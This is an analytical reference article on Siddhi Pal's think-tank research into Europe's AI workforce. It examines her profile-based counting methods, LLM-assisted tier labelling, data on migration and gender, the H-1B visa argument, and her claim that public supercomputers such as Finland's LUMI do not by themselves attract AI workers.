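# Siddhi Pal on Europe's AI workforce, public computing power and the AI Act's literacy duty

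## Who Siddhi Pal is and how she measures the AI workforce

Siddhi Pal is a policy researcher who studies how many people work in artificial intelligence in each country, where they trained, where they move and how many are women. She has published most of this work at Interface, a European technology policy think tank called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung until 2024. Official statistics are of little help because labour surveys tend to include AI workers in wider groups such as information technology staff, and people with the same job title, such as software engineer, may build machine learning systems or write conventional programs. Pal and her co-authors therefore count AI workers from public online profiles, and her figures on migration, gender and skills are all based on that count.

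### Career and publications

Pal has two master's degrees, one in public policy from Oxford and one in organisational and social psychology from the London School of Economics (LSE), according to her biography page, Interface's *Siddhi Pal*. She led programmes in India for Girl Up, the United Nations Foundation's gender justice campaign, and was a policy advisor at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where she worked on the shortage of advanced digital skills. The biography does not date either post. Her first Interface paper dates from July 2024. The biography, whose list of papers ends in October 2025, gives her title as "Senior Policy Researcher AI". Her latest dated title is Lead, AI Workforce and Innovation, which she held by 2 September 2026, according to the author page of *Germany's AI Divide* (2026). An undated contributor profile, Diplomatic Courier's *Siddhi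 Pal*, gives the same title. In November 2026 the programme page, Interface's *Artificial Intelligence*, did not list her among the staff, though it still carried her two newest papers. The page gave no reason, and the omission is not evidence that she has left or changed jobs.

Her publications at Interface, in order of date:

- *Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?* (31 July 2024), by Pal alone, on migration.
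- *AI's Missing Link* (10 October 2024), with Ruggero Marino Lazzaroni and Paula Mendoza, on the gender gap.
- *The Talent Domain* (9 April 2025), by Pal alone, a position statement on the EU's AI Continent Action Plan.
- *Technical Tiers* (29 April 2025), with Catherine Schneider and Lazzaroni, which sorts AI workers by technical depth.
- *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* (9 July 2025), with Schneider and Laura Nurski of the Centre for European Policy Studies, on workers and vacancies.
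- *La Dolce Vita Paradox* (11 September 2025), with Schneider, on Italy.
- *America's $100K H1B Visa Fee Just Created Europe's Biggest Tech Opportunity* (22 October 2025), with Leonardo Quattrucci, an op-ed on American work visas that first appeared in German in Tagesspiegel Background.
- *Decoupling Infrastructure and Talent* (after October 2025 and before September 2026), with Schneider, on Finland.
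- *Talent in, Talent out* (29 April 2026), with Schneider and Lazzaroni, an update on migration, skills and gender.
- *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (25 August 2026), with Lucia Velasco as first author and Schneider.
- *Germany's AI Divide* (2 September 2026), with Schneider, on the German states and industries.

She also wrote an op-ed, *Advanced AI Expert Migration*, for the magazine Diplomatic Courier. The Carl Zeiss Stiftung, a German foundation, paid for most of the workforce studies.

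The list includes nothing on semiconductors, thresholds of computing power or the rules for general-purpose AI models in the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on AI). Her colleagues at Interface covered those subjects, including Julia Christina Hess on chips and Lisa Soder on technical AI governance.

### Who counts as AI talent

"AI talent" in these papers means people whose online professional profiles show AI-related work or skills, but the exact test changed after the first paper. In July 2024, LinkedIn supplied both the data and the definition. According to Interface's migration brief, LinkedIn members counted if they listed at least two AI skills or worked in an AI occupation. Those skills range from machine learning and computer vision to data structures and Pandas, a common software library for handling tables. An AI occupation is one that requires high competency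 in such skills, such as machine learning engineer or data scientist. The rule is broad enough that an analyst who lists Pandas and data structures would qualify without ever having trained a model.

For the gender brief three months later, Pal and her co-authors used records on 659 million people from Revelio Labs, a company that collects public professional profiles and job postings in one database. They wrote their own rule for whom to include. A person qualified if any past job title contained "machine learning", "artificial intelligence", "computer vision" or "AI", or if their profile listed any of 11 skills, such as deep learning, neural networks or TensorFlow (a software library for building them). They dropped terms that brought in the wrong people. "NLP", which engineers use to mean natural language processing, also brought in personal coaches who practise neuro-linguistic programming,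 and "machine translation" brought in human translators.

This search found 1,587,621 people, the "1.6 million AI professionals" of her later papers. Of these, 63% qualified by skills alone, 26% by job titles alone, and 10% by both. About half of the skill matches came from skills that people had listed themselves, and Revelio's algorithms predicted the rest from other information in the profile. If the same split holds among people who qualified by skills alone, roughly half a million people were included because of a prediction. Someone who left the field years ago can also still count, because any past job title suffices.

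For Interface's gender brief, the team checked the rule by drawing 100 people at random from the pool and looking up their profiles online. They could not confirm 16 of them as AI talent, in some cases perhaps because the person had since edited or deleted the profile. They had no comparable test for AI workers the search missed.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have found the same two weaknesses in this way of counting. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* argues that searches by occupation or skill can overestimate the AI workforce by including too broad a set of roles, and can also miss cutting-edge technical jobs that fit no existing category. Pal's next study addressed one of these weaknesses.

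### The three tiers

*Technical Tiers* divides the pool by how closely people work with the technology. The groups are called categories in the 2025 study and tiers in her later papers.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Example job | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI-literate people in non-technical roles, or in unrelated fields with an interest in AI | Digital marketing specialist | Using AI tools, or managing their introduction |
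| 1 | Software and data professionals, who may use basic machine learning such as linear regression | Data analyst | Sorting customers into groups, forecasting from past figures |
| 2 | AI researchers and engineers, who develop, apply or study deep learning (many-layered neural networks) | Computer vision engineer | Image recognition systems, large language models |

Tier 0 includes everyone in the pool who fits neither of the technical tiers, so a headline figure for a country's "AI workforce" includes people who build no AI. In its April 2026 brief, Interface puts Germany's total at about 117,000, with nearly 25,000 people in Tier 0, more than 75,000 in Tier 1 and just over 17,000 in Tier 2. The AI researchers and engineers in Tier 2 make up about one in seven of the total.

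The tiers remove some of the excess that CSET describes, but they cannot add anyone the first search missed, because they sort only the people already in the pool.

To sort the profiles, Pal and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 from each of 31 countries (the OECD's members and India, leaving out countries with 1,000 or fewer people in the pool) and gave each profile separately to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They chose it because it was open, it did better than proprietary models in their preliminary tests, and they could use it without sending profiles to another company's servers. They used DSPy, a Stanford framework for improving prompts by systematic trial, to produce the instructions. For each profile, the model first wrote out reasoning based on the person's skills, education and job titles, then gave a label of 0, 1 or 2.

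The 2025 tier shares come from about 31,000 labelled profiles, although the study's summary gives a sample of 1.6 million. A thousand profiles per country is enough for a reasonable estimate of a single share. If a fifth of a country's sample falls in Tier 2, the margin of sampling error is about two and a half percentage points either way. Splitting the sample further, by gender or country of training, widens that margin, as the authors warn.

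### How accurate the labels are

The team labelled 100 profiles by hand, and the model's answers matched theirs on 80. The authors consider this sufficient for large-scale work and cite similar studies in which language models sorted policy texts by topic with 58% to 83% accuracy. But the test is small, and 80 right answers out of 100 give a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 87%, which the authors do not report. *Germany's AI Divide*, published in September 2026, gives the same 80% figure for a newer snapshot of the database, still with Llama 3.1.

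Interface's April 2026 brief responds to doubts about accuracy mainly by cautioning against reading too much into individual labels. It concedes that some profiles sit near a boundary and might get a different label on a second run, but says patterns at the level of countries and tiers are "more reliable than individual classifications". This is true for random errors. If the model places some people in too high a tier and about as many in too low a tier, the totals barely change.

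Errors need not balance in that way, though, and with a small group like Tier 2 they usually won't. Take an invented country with 1,000 profiles, of which 200 truly belong in Tier 2. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time about both groups. It recognises 160 of the 200 specialists. It also wrongly promotes 160 of the other 800 people. The count comes to 320, and a true share of 20% turns into 32%. The general rule is

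measured share = (p × s) + ((1 − p) × f)

where p is the true share of Tier 2, s is the fraction of real specialists the model recognises, and f is the fraction of everyone else it promotes by mistake. A bigger sample does nothing to s or f.

Comparisons between countries are reliable only if s and f are about the same everywhere. They may well differ, because job titles, languages and the ways people describe themselves vary between countries. For example, two countries might both have a true share of 20%, and the model might recognise 80% of the specialists in each. If it wrongly counts 5% of the others as specialists in one country and 10% in the other, the measured shares are 20% and 24%, even though the true shares are equal. The study gives only an overall accuracy figure, not one for each tier or country, so readers can't tell how large such errors are. Hand-labelling a few hundred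 profiles per country would help considerably in estimating them.

Changes within one country are somewhat more reliable, because a constant bias distorts the size of a change but not its direction, provided the model does better than chance. Even these comparisons rest on a database that shrank from 659 million people in the 2024 data to 616 million in September 2025.

### Guessing origin and gender

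Profiles seldom state nationality, so Pal uses the country of a person's first university degree as a stand-in for country of origin. This reference calls that the degree proxy. She justifies it with an OECD figure showing that only about 8% of bachelor's students in member countries come from abroad. The share varies widely, from up to 28% in Australia and New Zealand, 18% in the UK and 17% in Austria down to 4% in Italy and the United States. In India it is below 0.5%, so an Indian first degree is a good sign of Indian origin. A British first degree is a weaker sign of British origin, because an Indian student who took a bachelor's degree in London and now works in Dublin appears in the data as British talent.

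The proxy also errs in the other direction. Many Luxembourgers probably study abroad and come home, and the proxy counts them as foreigners. Interface acknowledges in its migration brief that France poses another problem because its grandes écoles lead to the equivalent of a master's degree without a bachelor's before it. The 8% figure also describes all students, and people who have already moved abroad to study may well be more likely than others to move again for work. If so, the proxy fails more often among migrants, the group it is supposed to identify. The proxy is better read as a record of where people trained.

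Revelio uses first names to estimate how likely each person is to be a woman, and anyone above 50% counts as female. Pal's team leaves out people without a prediction, about 2.1% of the EU data. The method classifies people only as men or women, and the team describes its results for rare names as essentially random. Random guesses would pull the estimated female share towards one half, overstating it in a field where women are a minority.

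The gender estimates also depend on the source of the name data. Interface's gender brief describes it in one place as social security records and in another as national census registries. The Italian study says directly that the model learned American assumptions about names. It gives the example of Andrea, which is generally a man's name in Italy and a woman's in the United States. Each male Andrea the model classifies as a woman raises Italy's measured share of women in AI. The study's check of 100 people could not confirm the gender of 12.

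### Who is missing from the data

People without a public profile do not appear at all. Some value their privacy, some have poor internet access, and some come from places where advertising one's career online is not the custom. Interface's gender brief compares the number of profiles with the size of each country's labour force:

| Country | Profiles as a share of the labour force |
|---|---|
| United States | 94% |
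| Netherlands | 89% |
| France | 64% |
| Germany | 25% |
| Poland | 23% |
| India | 11% |
| South Korea | 7.6% |
| China | 3.9% |
| Japan | 3.4% |

Privacy concerns may be one reason for Germany's low figure, according to the brief. Revelio gives extra weight to the jobs and places that its data underrepresent, which helps when the people in the data resemble those who are missing. Pal and her co-authors argue that the data suit AI workers, who are comfortable online and have something to gain from a profile. For India, they simply assume that most AI talent is in the data.

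The April 2026 brief leaves out China's domestic workforce because the platforms behind Revelio's data have few Chinese users. The authors stress that this gap is a limitation of the data, not a finding about China. They cite other research that puts the technology workforces of cities like Beijing and Shanghai above 500,000 people. Chinese-trained people who work abroad are included if they have a profile. Any "global" total in these papers therefore excludes the domestic workforce of one of the two or three largest AI powers.

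Japan, however, is included even though its coverage is even thinner than China's. In *Technical Tiers*, South Korea has the highest share of Tier 2 specialists, at 27%, and Japan the third highest, at 20%. Those shares may be accurate, but if the Koreans and Japanese who keep profiles on these platforms are disproportionately researchers and engineers with international careers, the ranking partly measures who uses the platforms. The European comparisons have a milder version of the same problem, because coverage is 25% in Germany and 89% in the Netherlands.

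The search doesn't find every AI worker who has a profile. It can miss a "Principal Engineer" who lists no AI skills, and it is more likely to miss people in countries where job titles are not usually in English. It also has no good way to find people who design AI chips, because Revelio's list of skills may not cover their specialism.

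## Can Europe attract and keep AI workers?

Pal argues that Europe can attract and keep AI workers if its governments act quickly. European universities train many of these workers, she says, but employers also rely on people who trained in other countries, and for years the United States could outbid Europe for both groups. American visa restrictions have now given some of these people a reason to look elsewhere. Her case is stronger on what Europe could offer them than on whether they have started to come, because many of the yearly changes in her data are about as large as the differences between her sources' figures.

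### The opening in American visa policy

She makes the argument most forcefully in the October 2025 op-ed with Quattrucci, who teaches innovation at Sciences Po in Paris. A month earlier, the Trump administration had raised the cost of a new H-1B petition from $1,500 to $100,000. American employers use the H-1B visa to hire skilled foreigners. According to the op-ed, more than 60% of H-1B holders are highly qualified tech workers, and American startups could no longer afford them. European startups could offer these workers company shares, lower rent relative to pay, and an EU Blue Card, the residence permit for highly skilled workers from outside the EU.

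Pal and Quattrucci consider the Blue Card too slow and rigid to attract AI workers. It takes 90 days to process, compared with three weeks for Britain's Global Talent visa, and its salary thresholds exclude startup jobs that pay partly in shares. They propose an EU "Innovation Visa" that governments would issue within 48 hours. It would count shares towards the salary requirement, last at least five years, let spouses work and let holders work anywhere in the EU.

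The op-ed's evidence of demand is thin. The head of the British startup Cleo reported more than 1,000 messages from skilled workers considering leaving the US, but sending a message doesn't commit anyone to moving. The op-ed also refers to Europe's "1.2 million gap". The Parliament Magazine's *How Washington's visa overhaul could narrow Europe's tech gap* describes this as a shortage of highly skilled tech workers, a much larger group than AI specialists.

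Europe's potential gain also depends on how long the fee lasts and who pays it. According to the op-ed, the fee applies to new petitions, but Interface wrote in its April 2026 brief that it also covers amendments and extensions of existing visas. If it covers only new petitions, it mostly affects people who have not yet moved to America, such as the young machine learning engineer from Bangalore in the op-ed. Engineers already in Silicon Valley would have much less reason to leave.

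### From brain drain to competition

Pal's work began more pessimistically, with the July 2024 brief in which Interface warned that European countries were losing significant AI talent to the United States, including foreigners they had trained. The LinkedIn data behind that warning, from January to early June 2024, are more mixed. Germany lost AI workers to the UK, Switzerland and especially the US, but still gained overall because others arrived from countries such as India. Of the six countries with migration data, only France had more AI workers leaving than arriving.

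The brief also reported that 37% of the EU's AI workers had a foreign first degree. About 13% of all EU employees were born abroad. In February 2025 Pal repeated the 37% figure as the share of the EU's AI workforce that "comes from abroad", which is easy to misread. The figure is an average of national shares, so an Italian graduate working in Munich counts as foreign. The share with a first degree from outside the EU must therefore be smaller. Interface's *AI Labour Markets*, a page on the team's work, gives 30% for Europe's reliance on international expertise, with no explanation of the difference.

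In a February 2025 op-ed, *The EU's AI moment can stop tech talent brain drain*, Pal (2025) also argued that responsible AI and inclusive workplaces would attract people to Europe. She expected them to appeal most to women in tech, given Donald Trump's campaign against diversity programmes. Her evidence was that tech hiring had nearly levelled off in Silicon Valley while EU recruitment accelerated. That is a good reason to think jobs were easier to find in Europe, but it is little evidence that people chose Europe for its values.

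By April 2026 the tone had changed again. Interface reported that more AI workers were moving from the US to Europe than the other way, for the first time in years, and that the origins of the workforce had shifted between April 2024 and September 2025:

| Share of AI workers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian-trained, in the EU | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| Indian-trained, in Ireland | 21.9% | 29.8% |
| Indian-trained, in the US | 15.6% | 19.0% |
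| Chinese-trained, in France | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Chinese-trained, in the US | 10.6% | 7.7% |
| Chinese-trained, in Singapore | 15.3% | 10.8% |
| Home-trained, in Germany | 46.0% | 49.8% |
| Home-trained, in Finland | 50.2% | 59.1% |

Pal and her co-authors conclude that training AI workers at home and attracting them from abroad are complementary, and that a country needs to do both.

### Have workers started moving to Europe?

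The reversal in moves between Europe and the US is real but small, and the finding may not be about AI workers specifically. The brief gives no numbers for it, and it appears to come from Revelio Labs' *From Silicon Valley to the Seine* (2026), an analysis of tech workers in general. Moves in both directions had fallen since 2023, and the balance "slightly reversed" in Europe's favour because moves to the US had fallen further.

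Interface also cites a rise in the share of US workers switching to a job abroad, from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. The percentages seem to be of workers who changed jobs, not of all US workers. According to CBS News, they include people who work remotely from another country for an American company, and they cover all destinations, not only Europe.

The consultancy BCG gives a different account of the same period in *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025). It notes that flows of tech talent into the US began to decline more than two years before the recent policy changes, and attributes most of the decline to weaker hiring in American tech and lower mobility worldwide. If BCG is right, a recovery in American hiring could draw more tech workers to the US again, even with the visa restrictions in place.

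Later figures in BCG's *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025) are even less favourable to Europe. In the year to August 2025, the number of highly skilled people who moved between countries fell by 8.5%, to about 2.4 million. The US market share rose by 2.4 percentage points, the traditional European hubs lost share, and Germany's share in AI slipped slightly. These figures contradict the idea that Europe was winning the wider competition, but they are compatible with Revelio's finding, since the US can lose a few workers to Europe while gaining more from everywhere else.

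None of these figures can be used to test the H-1B argument, because BCG's cover a year that ended before the fee existed and Interface's stop in the month it was announced. In Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*, Pal said that a change in sentiment can redirect people before any hard policy does. That is plausible, and in the same article her co-author Catherine Schneider described tech workers seeking transfers from American to European offices.

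Revelio found that tech workers who move from the US to Europe are more often mid-career or senior than other American movers. They earn less after moving but usually rank at least as high among local earners as they did before. But the share of US PhD graduates who take their first job in Europe keeps falling, according to another Revelio analysis reported in Learning News' *US PhD graduates turn away from Europe*. European openings for PhDs have increased, but weak salary growth leaves American industry more attractive.

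### How solid are the shifts in origin?

The rise in Indian-trained workers is Interface's best evidence of a new source of talent for Europe, and the January 2026 trade agreement between the EU and India, which includes a framework for worker mobility, may extend that rise. But before the fee, the Indian-trained share of the AI workforce grew faster in the US, by 3.4 percentage points compared with 0.6 in the EU.

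Ireland's increase of 7.9 points is much larger, but it is measured from a 2024 baseline of 21.9% in the Revelio data. Interface's earlier brief used LinkedIn data and put the Indian-trained share that year at 28%. The increase from that figure would be less than two points. Comparing Revelio figures with each other is the better method, but the gap of about six points between the two 2024 figures is a reason to treat the size of the increase with caution.

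The decline in Chinese-trained workers is oddly similar across countries. Their share fell by 27% of its earlier value in France, 27% in the US and 29% in Singapore. Interface attributes the decline to Beijing's efforts to bring people home, along with suspicion and funding limits abroad. A strong pull from China could produce similar falls in such different countries, but so could a change in how many Chinese-trained people the database captures. Interface can't check whether the workers returned to China, because it has no usable data on China's own workforce.

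The share of a country's AI workers who trained there excludes graduates who left, and it rises when foreign-trained workers leave. The larger home-trained shares in Germany and Finland therefore don't establish successful education policy or better retention, though Interface reads them as signs of both. Finland's increase was also very fast for an education policy. If no foreign-trained workers had left, the number of home-trained AI workers there would have had to grow by about 43% within 17 months.

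The German figures are harder to reconcile:

- The LinkedIn data for 2024 imply that 55% of AI workers in Germany trained there.
- Revelio's data give 46% for the same year and 49.8% for September 2025.
- In *Germany's AI Divide*, based on the same September 2025 snapshot, Pal and Schneider report that Berlin has the highest foreign-trained share of any state, at 38%. The home-trained share for the whole country must then be at least 62%.

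The discrepancy is at least 12 points, more than three times the yearly rise that Interface reports. Pal and Schneider do not discuss it, but it may arise because the papers treat profiles with no stated place of study differently.

The least believable changes are in Tier 2, the AI researchers and engineers. Science|Business reported from Interface's data that their number grew within a year by 65% in Germany, 87% in the Netherlands and 117% in Italy, and fell by 45% in France. It cautioned that methodology could explain some of this. Pal took the figures as a sign that Germany and the Netherlands were replacing Paris as destinations for talent. French visa data point the same way, but long-term talent visas fell by 7.9% in 2025, far less than the reported 45% fall in researchers and engineers. Revelio also found that France still had the largest net gain of American tech workers.

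### Why people come and why they leave

The country studies are more useful on motives, because Pal and Schneider interviewed people for them. Interface's *La Dolce Vita Paradox* (2025) describes Italy as a country where people want to live but find it hard to build a career. Of the nearly 25,000 AI workers in its Italian data, 87.9% took their first degree in Italy. Interviewees blamed low pay, employers who prefer Italians and Italian speakers, and an academic career path almost closed to foreigners after a postdoc. Italians leave for similar reasons and most often go to Switzerland, where wages are higher.

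Pal said that AI workers who had moved to Milan for a better quality of life were universally disappointed, according to Science|Business' *EU leaders hope the continent's Dolce Vita will lure AI experts*. Some described staying at work until nine in the evening, and others complained about rents. The study rests on seven interviews, several of them with officials and academics, so "universally" refers to very few workers. Still, their complaints count against the H-1B op-ed, which lists cheaper living among Europe's advantages.

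Italy has offered tax breaks to returning workers since 2010, and they did bring people back. One scheme exempted 70% to 90% of returning workers' income. People who qualified became 27% more likely to return than before, which is better evidence that the breaks worked than the 75,000 Italians who came home in 2021, since many of them would have come anyway. But one interviewee knew of Italians who had gone abroad for two years just to qualify. The government cut the scheme back, citing €1.3 billion in lost revenue. Pal and Schneider want it restored, with exemptions of 80% to 90% for AI workers who move to the south and 50% to 60% in the north, but they do not estimate how many more people this would bring or what it would cost.

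Germany has less trouble attracting workers. It issued 72% of all EU Blue Cards in 2024, and in 13 of its 16 states at least a quarter of AI workers took their first degree abroad. Those educated abroad cluster in Berlin's startups and, to a lesser extent, in Munich. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the largest state economy, they make up less than a quarter of AI workers. Pal and Schneider suspect that language requirements in industrial workplaces keep foreigners out of the manufacturers that need them. They cite a 2025 survey of expatriates that ranked Germany 42nd of 46 countries overall, and last for practical matters such as housing, administration and language.

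Pal and Schneider advise judging policy by how many people are still in Germany after five years, instead of by how many visas it issues. They also call for English-speaking public offices in the main AI hubs, language teaching that employers help pay for, and more housing. The five-year measure is a good idea, partly because nobody yet knows how serious the problem is. Pal and Schneider cannot follow individuals through their data, and the outflows they cite come from five months of LinkedIn records in 2024. They also note that Blue Card holders tend to stay in Germany for long periods.

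### Women in the AI workforce

Europe's AI sector will have to become more inclusive if inclusive workplaces are to be one of Europe's attractions. In *AI's Missing Link*, the October 2024 brief, Interface found that women made up 22% of AI workers worldwide, 20.3% in Germany and 22.4% in Sweden. Both countries are among the top five in Europe on the World Economic Forum's general index of gender equality. In Latvia and Finland, the share of women exceeded 40%. The worldwide figure depends on who counts as an AI worker, and in April 2026 Interface cited an International Labour Organization estimate of about 30% for 2022.

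Women hold a smaller share of the more technical jobs. Across the EU countries in the April 2026 brief, they average 36.7% of Tier 0 (AI-literate people in non-technical roles), 24.9% of Tier 1 (software and data professionals) and 20.9% of Tier 2.

Women are also scarcer in senior jobs. In Italy their share falls from 35.4% at entry level to 14.2% in senior positions. Pal and Schneider call this a "leaky pipeline" and blame unequal pay, insecure contracts and long hours. Pal has also described a "boys club" atmosphere in some AI firms that keeps women out of decision-making. These explanations may well be right, but the figures compare different people at one moment and don't follow the same women over time. Today's senior staff started when fewer women may have entered the field, and Revelio uses age to work out seniority, so some of the drop would appear even if no woman had ever left.

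Germany is Interface's main example of a country moving backwards. The brief reports that Germany's workforce parity gap (women's share of the whole workforce minus their share of the AI workforce) widened from 19.2 to 23.3 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Women's share fell in all three tiers, but by far too little to explain the wider gap. The calculation below, which is not Interface's, multiplies the fall in each tier by that tier's share of the German AI workforce in 2025.

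| Tier | People in 2025 | Share of total | Women, 2024 | Women, 2025 | Effect on women's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | 21% | 30.4% | 28.9% | −0.32 points |
| 1 | 75,000 | 64% | 22.7% | 22.4% | −0.19 points |
| 2 | 17,000 | 15% | 21.4% | 19.3% | −0.31 points |
| All | 117,000 | 100% | | | −0.82 points |

The falls within tiers account for about 0.8 of the 4.1 points, leaving 3.3. Women's share of the whole German workforce is very unlikely to have risen enough in 17 months to explain the rest. A smaller Tier 0 would also mean fewer women overall, but it would have had to shrink from about 62% of Germany's AI workforce in 2024 to 21% a year later. People don't change jobs on that scale, though a change in how the language model sorted the profiles could have had the same effect.

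The most likely explanation is that the 2024 baseline is faulty or incompatible. The 2025 figures are consistent, since the tier shares put women at 23.3% of German AI workers, and adding the parity gap gives a plausible 46.6% for the whole workforce. If the workforce share was the same in 2024, that year's gap implies that women were 27.4% of AI workers, but Interface's October 2024 brief gives 20.3%. That figure is also lower than women's share in every 2024 tier, which is impossible for an average of those tiers.

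France has a milder version of the problem. Its gender gap reportedly narrowed by 1.7 points, although women's share rose by no more than 1.5 points in any tier and fell by six in Tier 0. Pal and her co-authors already doubt that the narrowing is progress, because women's share would also rise if a mostly male group of foreign workers shrank.

Even the falls within the German tiers may be sampling noise. If the 2024 shares come from samples of 1,000 profiles per country, as in *Technical Tiers*, only about 150 of the German profiles would be in Tier 2. The margin of error on women's share would then be more than six points either way, about three times the reported fall. Interface describes such small changes as early signals, not definitive trends. The evidence that women's share of Germany's AI workforce is low is much stronger than the evidence that it is falling, since all these sources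 put it below a third.

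## Does public computing power attract AI workers?

Pal argues that computing power alone does not attract AI workers. Her main evidence comes from Finland, which hosts one of Europe's fastest supercomputers in a region where very few AI workers live. The Finnish case is convincing evidence that researchers can use a powerful machine without moving to it. It is much weaker evidence on whether the machine made Finland as a whole more attractive to AI workers, because her study has no figures from before the supercomputer opened and does not compare Finland with another country.

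Governments can use compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, to decide which developers to regulate. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it puts extra duties on the model's provider. Governments can also pay for compute in the hope of building an AI industry, which is the policy Pal writes about.

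### The Commission's case

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) calls powerful computers "an important element for attracting academic, technical, and industrial talent". The plan offers no evidence for this claim, but the claim underlies a large building programme. An AI Factory combines a supercomputer of up to 25,000 advanced AI chips with data, training and support for researchers and companies. By April 2025 the Commission had selected 13 AI Factories. It expected total investment in supercomputers and AI Factories to reach €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. An AI Gigafactory would have more than 100,000 chips, enough to train very large models, and private investors would share the cost.

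Public computing power could plausibly attract AI workers. Few universities own thousands of AI chips, so a researcher who can get time on a public machine has one less reason to join an American company. But researchers don't have to live near the machine to use it. The plan provides for "Antennas", which give users in one country remote access to an AI Factory in another.

*Decoupling Infrastructure and Talent* (Pal and Schneider, 2026) treats the Commission's sentence as an assumption that compute will draw the workers needed to use it. In an undated interview with Workcode, Pal said, "Infrastructure alone doesn't attract talent." The Commission never claimed that it did, and its plan has a separate part on skills, which includes attracting and keeping workers from outside the EU. The disagreement is about how much difference compute makes to attracting workers, and whether the rest of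 the plan is strong enough.

### A supercomputer far from the AI workers

The Finland study, published in January 2026, draws on nearly 25,000 profiles from Revelio Labs and six interviews, mainly with people in universities, government and industry. Its central example is LUMI, a €200 million supercomputer in Kajaani, a town more than 400 kilometres north of Helsinki. LUMI was Europe's fastest supercomputer from 2022 to 2024, yet Pal and Schneider found very few AI workers in Kainuu, the region around it.

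They call this an anomaly but explain it. CSC, the Finnish IT centre that runs LUMI, has its main offices in Espoo, next to Helsinki. Eleven countries share the machine, and its users log in remotely. Even some people who work on LUMI live in Denmark or India, according to their LinkedIn profiles. They conclude that a supercomputer's location is a poor indicator of who uses it.

The AI Factory built around LUMI works in much the same way. Its main training hub is at Aalto University in Espoo, with satellite hubs in partner countries. It has hired some AI experts and trained hundreds of people, but one interviewee said that most participants were students and researchers already at Finnish universities. The interviewee also said that some potential users think LUMI is only for problems on the scale of climate change or cancer. To attract companies, the factory offers free trials of one or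 two months and help from named experts. Pal and Schneider recommend that other sites budget for this kind of support. That seems sensible, although the evidence that it works comes from someone who appears to be affiliated with the factory, since they call its staff "our experts".

Private data centres have brought few AI jobs either. Finland's cheap electricity and cool climate have attracted Google, Microsoft and TikTok. Google has invested more than €4.5 billion in the country, but its campus in Hamina employs only 400 people, including security guards and electricians. TikTok plans to hire 200 for its centre in Kouvola. Pal and Schneider see foreign ownership as part of the problem, because Finland hosts the machines without getting much of the profit or control. That may be a good reason to care about ownership, but it has little bearing on AI jobs, because a Finnish-owned data centre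 would need about the same staff.

### Ethics, language and family ties

The study's account of Finland also weakens the claim in Pal's February 2025 op-ed that responsible AI would attract people to Europe. Finland adopted one of Europe's first national AI strategies in 2017. It later ran a programme to bring AI into public services ethically and a research project on algorithmic discrimination. More than a million people have enrolled in Elements of AI, a free online course from the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor. According to Pal and Schneider, these efforts won international recognition, but the number of AI workers did not grow to match.

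The study describes ethics and trust as "necessary but insufficient" for building a large workforce. It gives no evidence that they are necessary. The United States and India have the largest AI workforces in Interface's April 2026 data, and neither is known for strict AI ethics policy.

The interviews offer better clues about why people do or don't come. Finland's Talent Boost programme aims to issue work permits in under a month, reduce bureaucracy and expand English-language childcare. But one interviewee said that most of the foreigners their organisation had managed to hire already had a spouse or some other tie to Finland. Others were put off by the distance and the language, even though living there in English is fairly easy. If that is typical, a faster supercomputer would change few people's minds. However, the study did not interview a group of workers who had considered Finland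 and gone elsewhere, and they would know best why people decide against it.

Pal and Schneider make five recommendations:

- Plan for workers separately from infrastructure. Governments should put training facilities and research jobs at computing sites, require operators to hire locally, and set up partnerships with regional educational institutions before a site opens.
- Commit to gender equality policies that last for decades.
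- Help foreign workers stay, through English-language childcare, schools and healthcare, and programmes for their partners.
- Develop several regional tech hubs, so that AI workers do not all gather in the capital.
- Create routes from basic AI courses into technical training and jobs.

The third recommendation fits the interviews well. The first is harder to reconcile with what happened in Finland. LUMI's training hub is near the students who use it, and moving it to Kajaani would put it hundreds of kilometres from most of them. A local hiring rule could create useful technician jobs, but it can't produce AI researchers in a region that has almost none.

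### Is Finland's AI workforce small?

Finland appears to have more than three times as many AI workers per inhabitant as Germany. Its 25,000 AI workers amount to about 4.5 per 1,000 of its roughly 5.6 million people, while Germany's 117,000, a figure from Interface's April 2026 brief, amount to about 1.4 per 1,000. Pal and Schneider call Finland's AI workforce modest compared with those of France and Germany, which is true in absolute numbers. But the difference in population makes that comparison a weak basis for saying that Finland's investment in compute failed to bring proportional growth.

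The Finnish and German counts both use Revelio's 2025 database, but the Finland study does not state how it decides who is an AI worker, so the two may not match exactly. Germany's thin coverage in Revelio's data is a bigger problem. If coverage is around 80% in Finland, against 25% in Germany, that difference alone could explain the whole gap. Sweden or the Netherlands would be a fairer comparison than Germany. Even if Finland's lead is real, LUMI may have had little to do with it, since Finland had Nokia and strong technical universities long before.

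The study's regional figures are also inconsistent. It reports nearly 9,000 AI workers in Uusimaa, the region that includes Helsinki, and describes them as "almost half" of the national total, but 9,000 is only 36% of the 25,000 total. Uusimaa has about a third of Finland's people and jobs, so at 36%, AI workers would be hardly more concentrated there than everyone else, and regional concentration would be much less of a concern. "Almost half" would be right if the total were below 20,000, perhaps because profiles with no region were left out, but the study does not explain this.

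The study says that investment in infrastructure has not produced proportional growth in the workforce, but its biggest gap is that it reports the size of the workforce at only one point in time. It therefore can't rule out that Finland's AI workforce grew quickly after LUMI opened, or that it would have grown more slowly without LUMI.

### Ten of thirteen AI Factories

Pal had already made a similar argument about the whole network of AI Factories. Interface's *The Talent Domain*, her same-day response to the Action Plan, says that 10 of the 13 planned sites are "not close enough" to existing pools of AI talent. She warned that they would have to compete for staff and might "stand partially empty". The statement doesn't specify how close a site must be, what counts as a talent pool, or which three sites are close enough.

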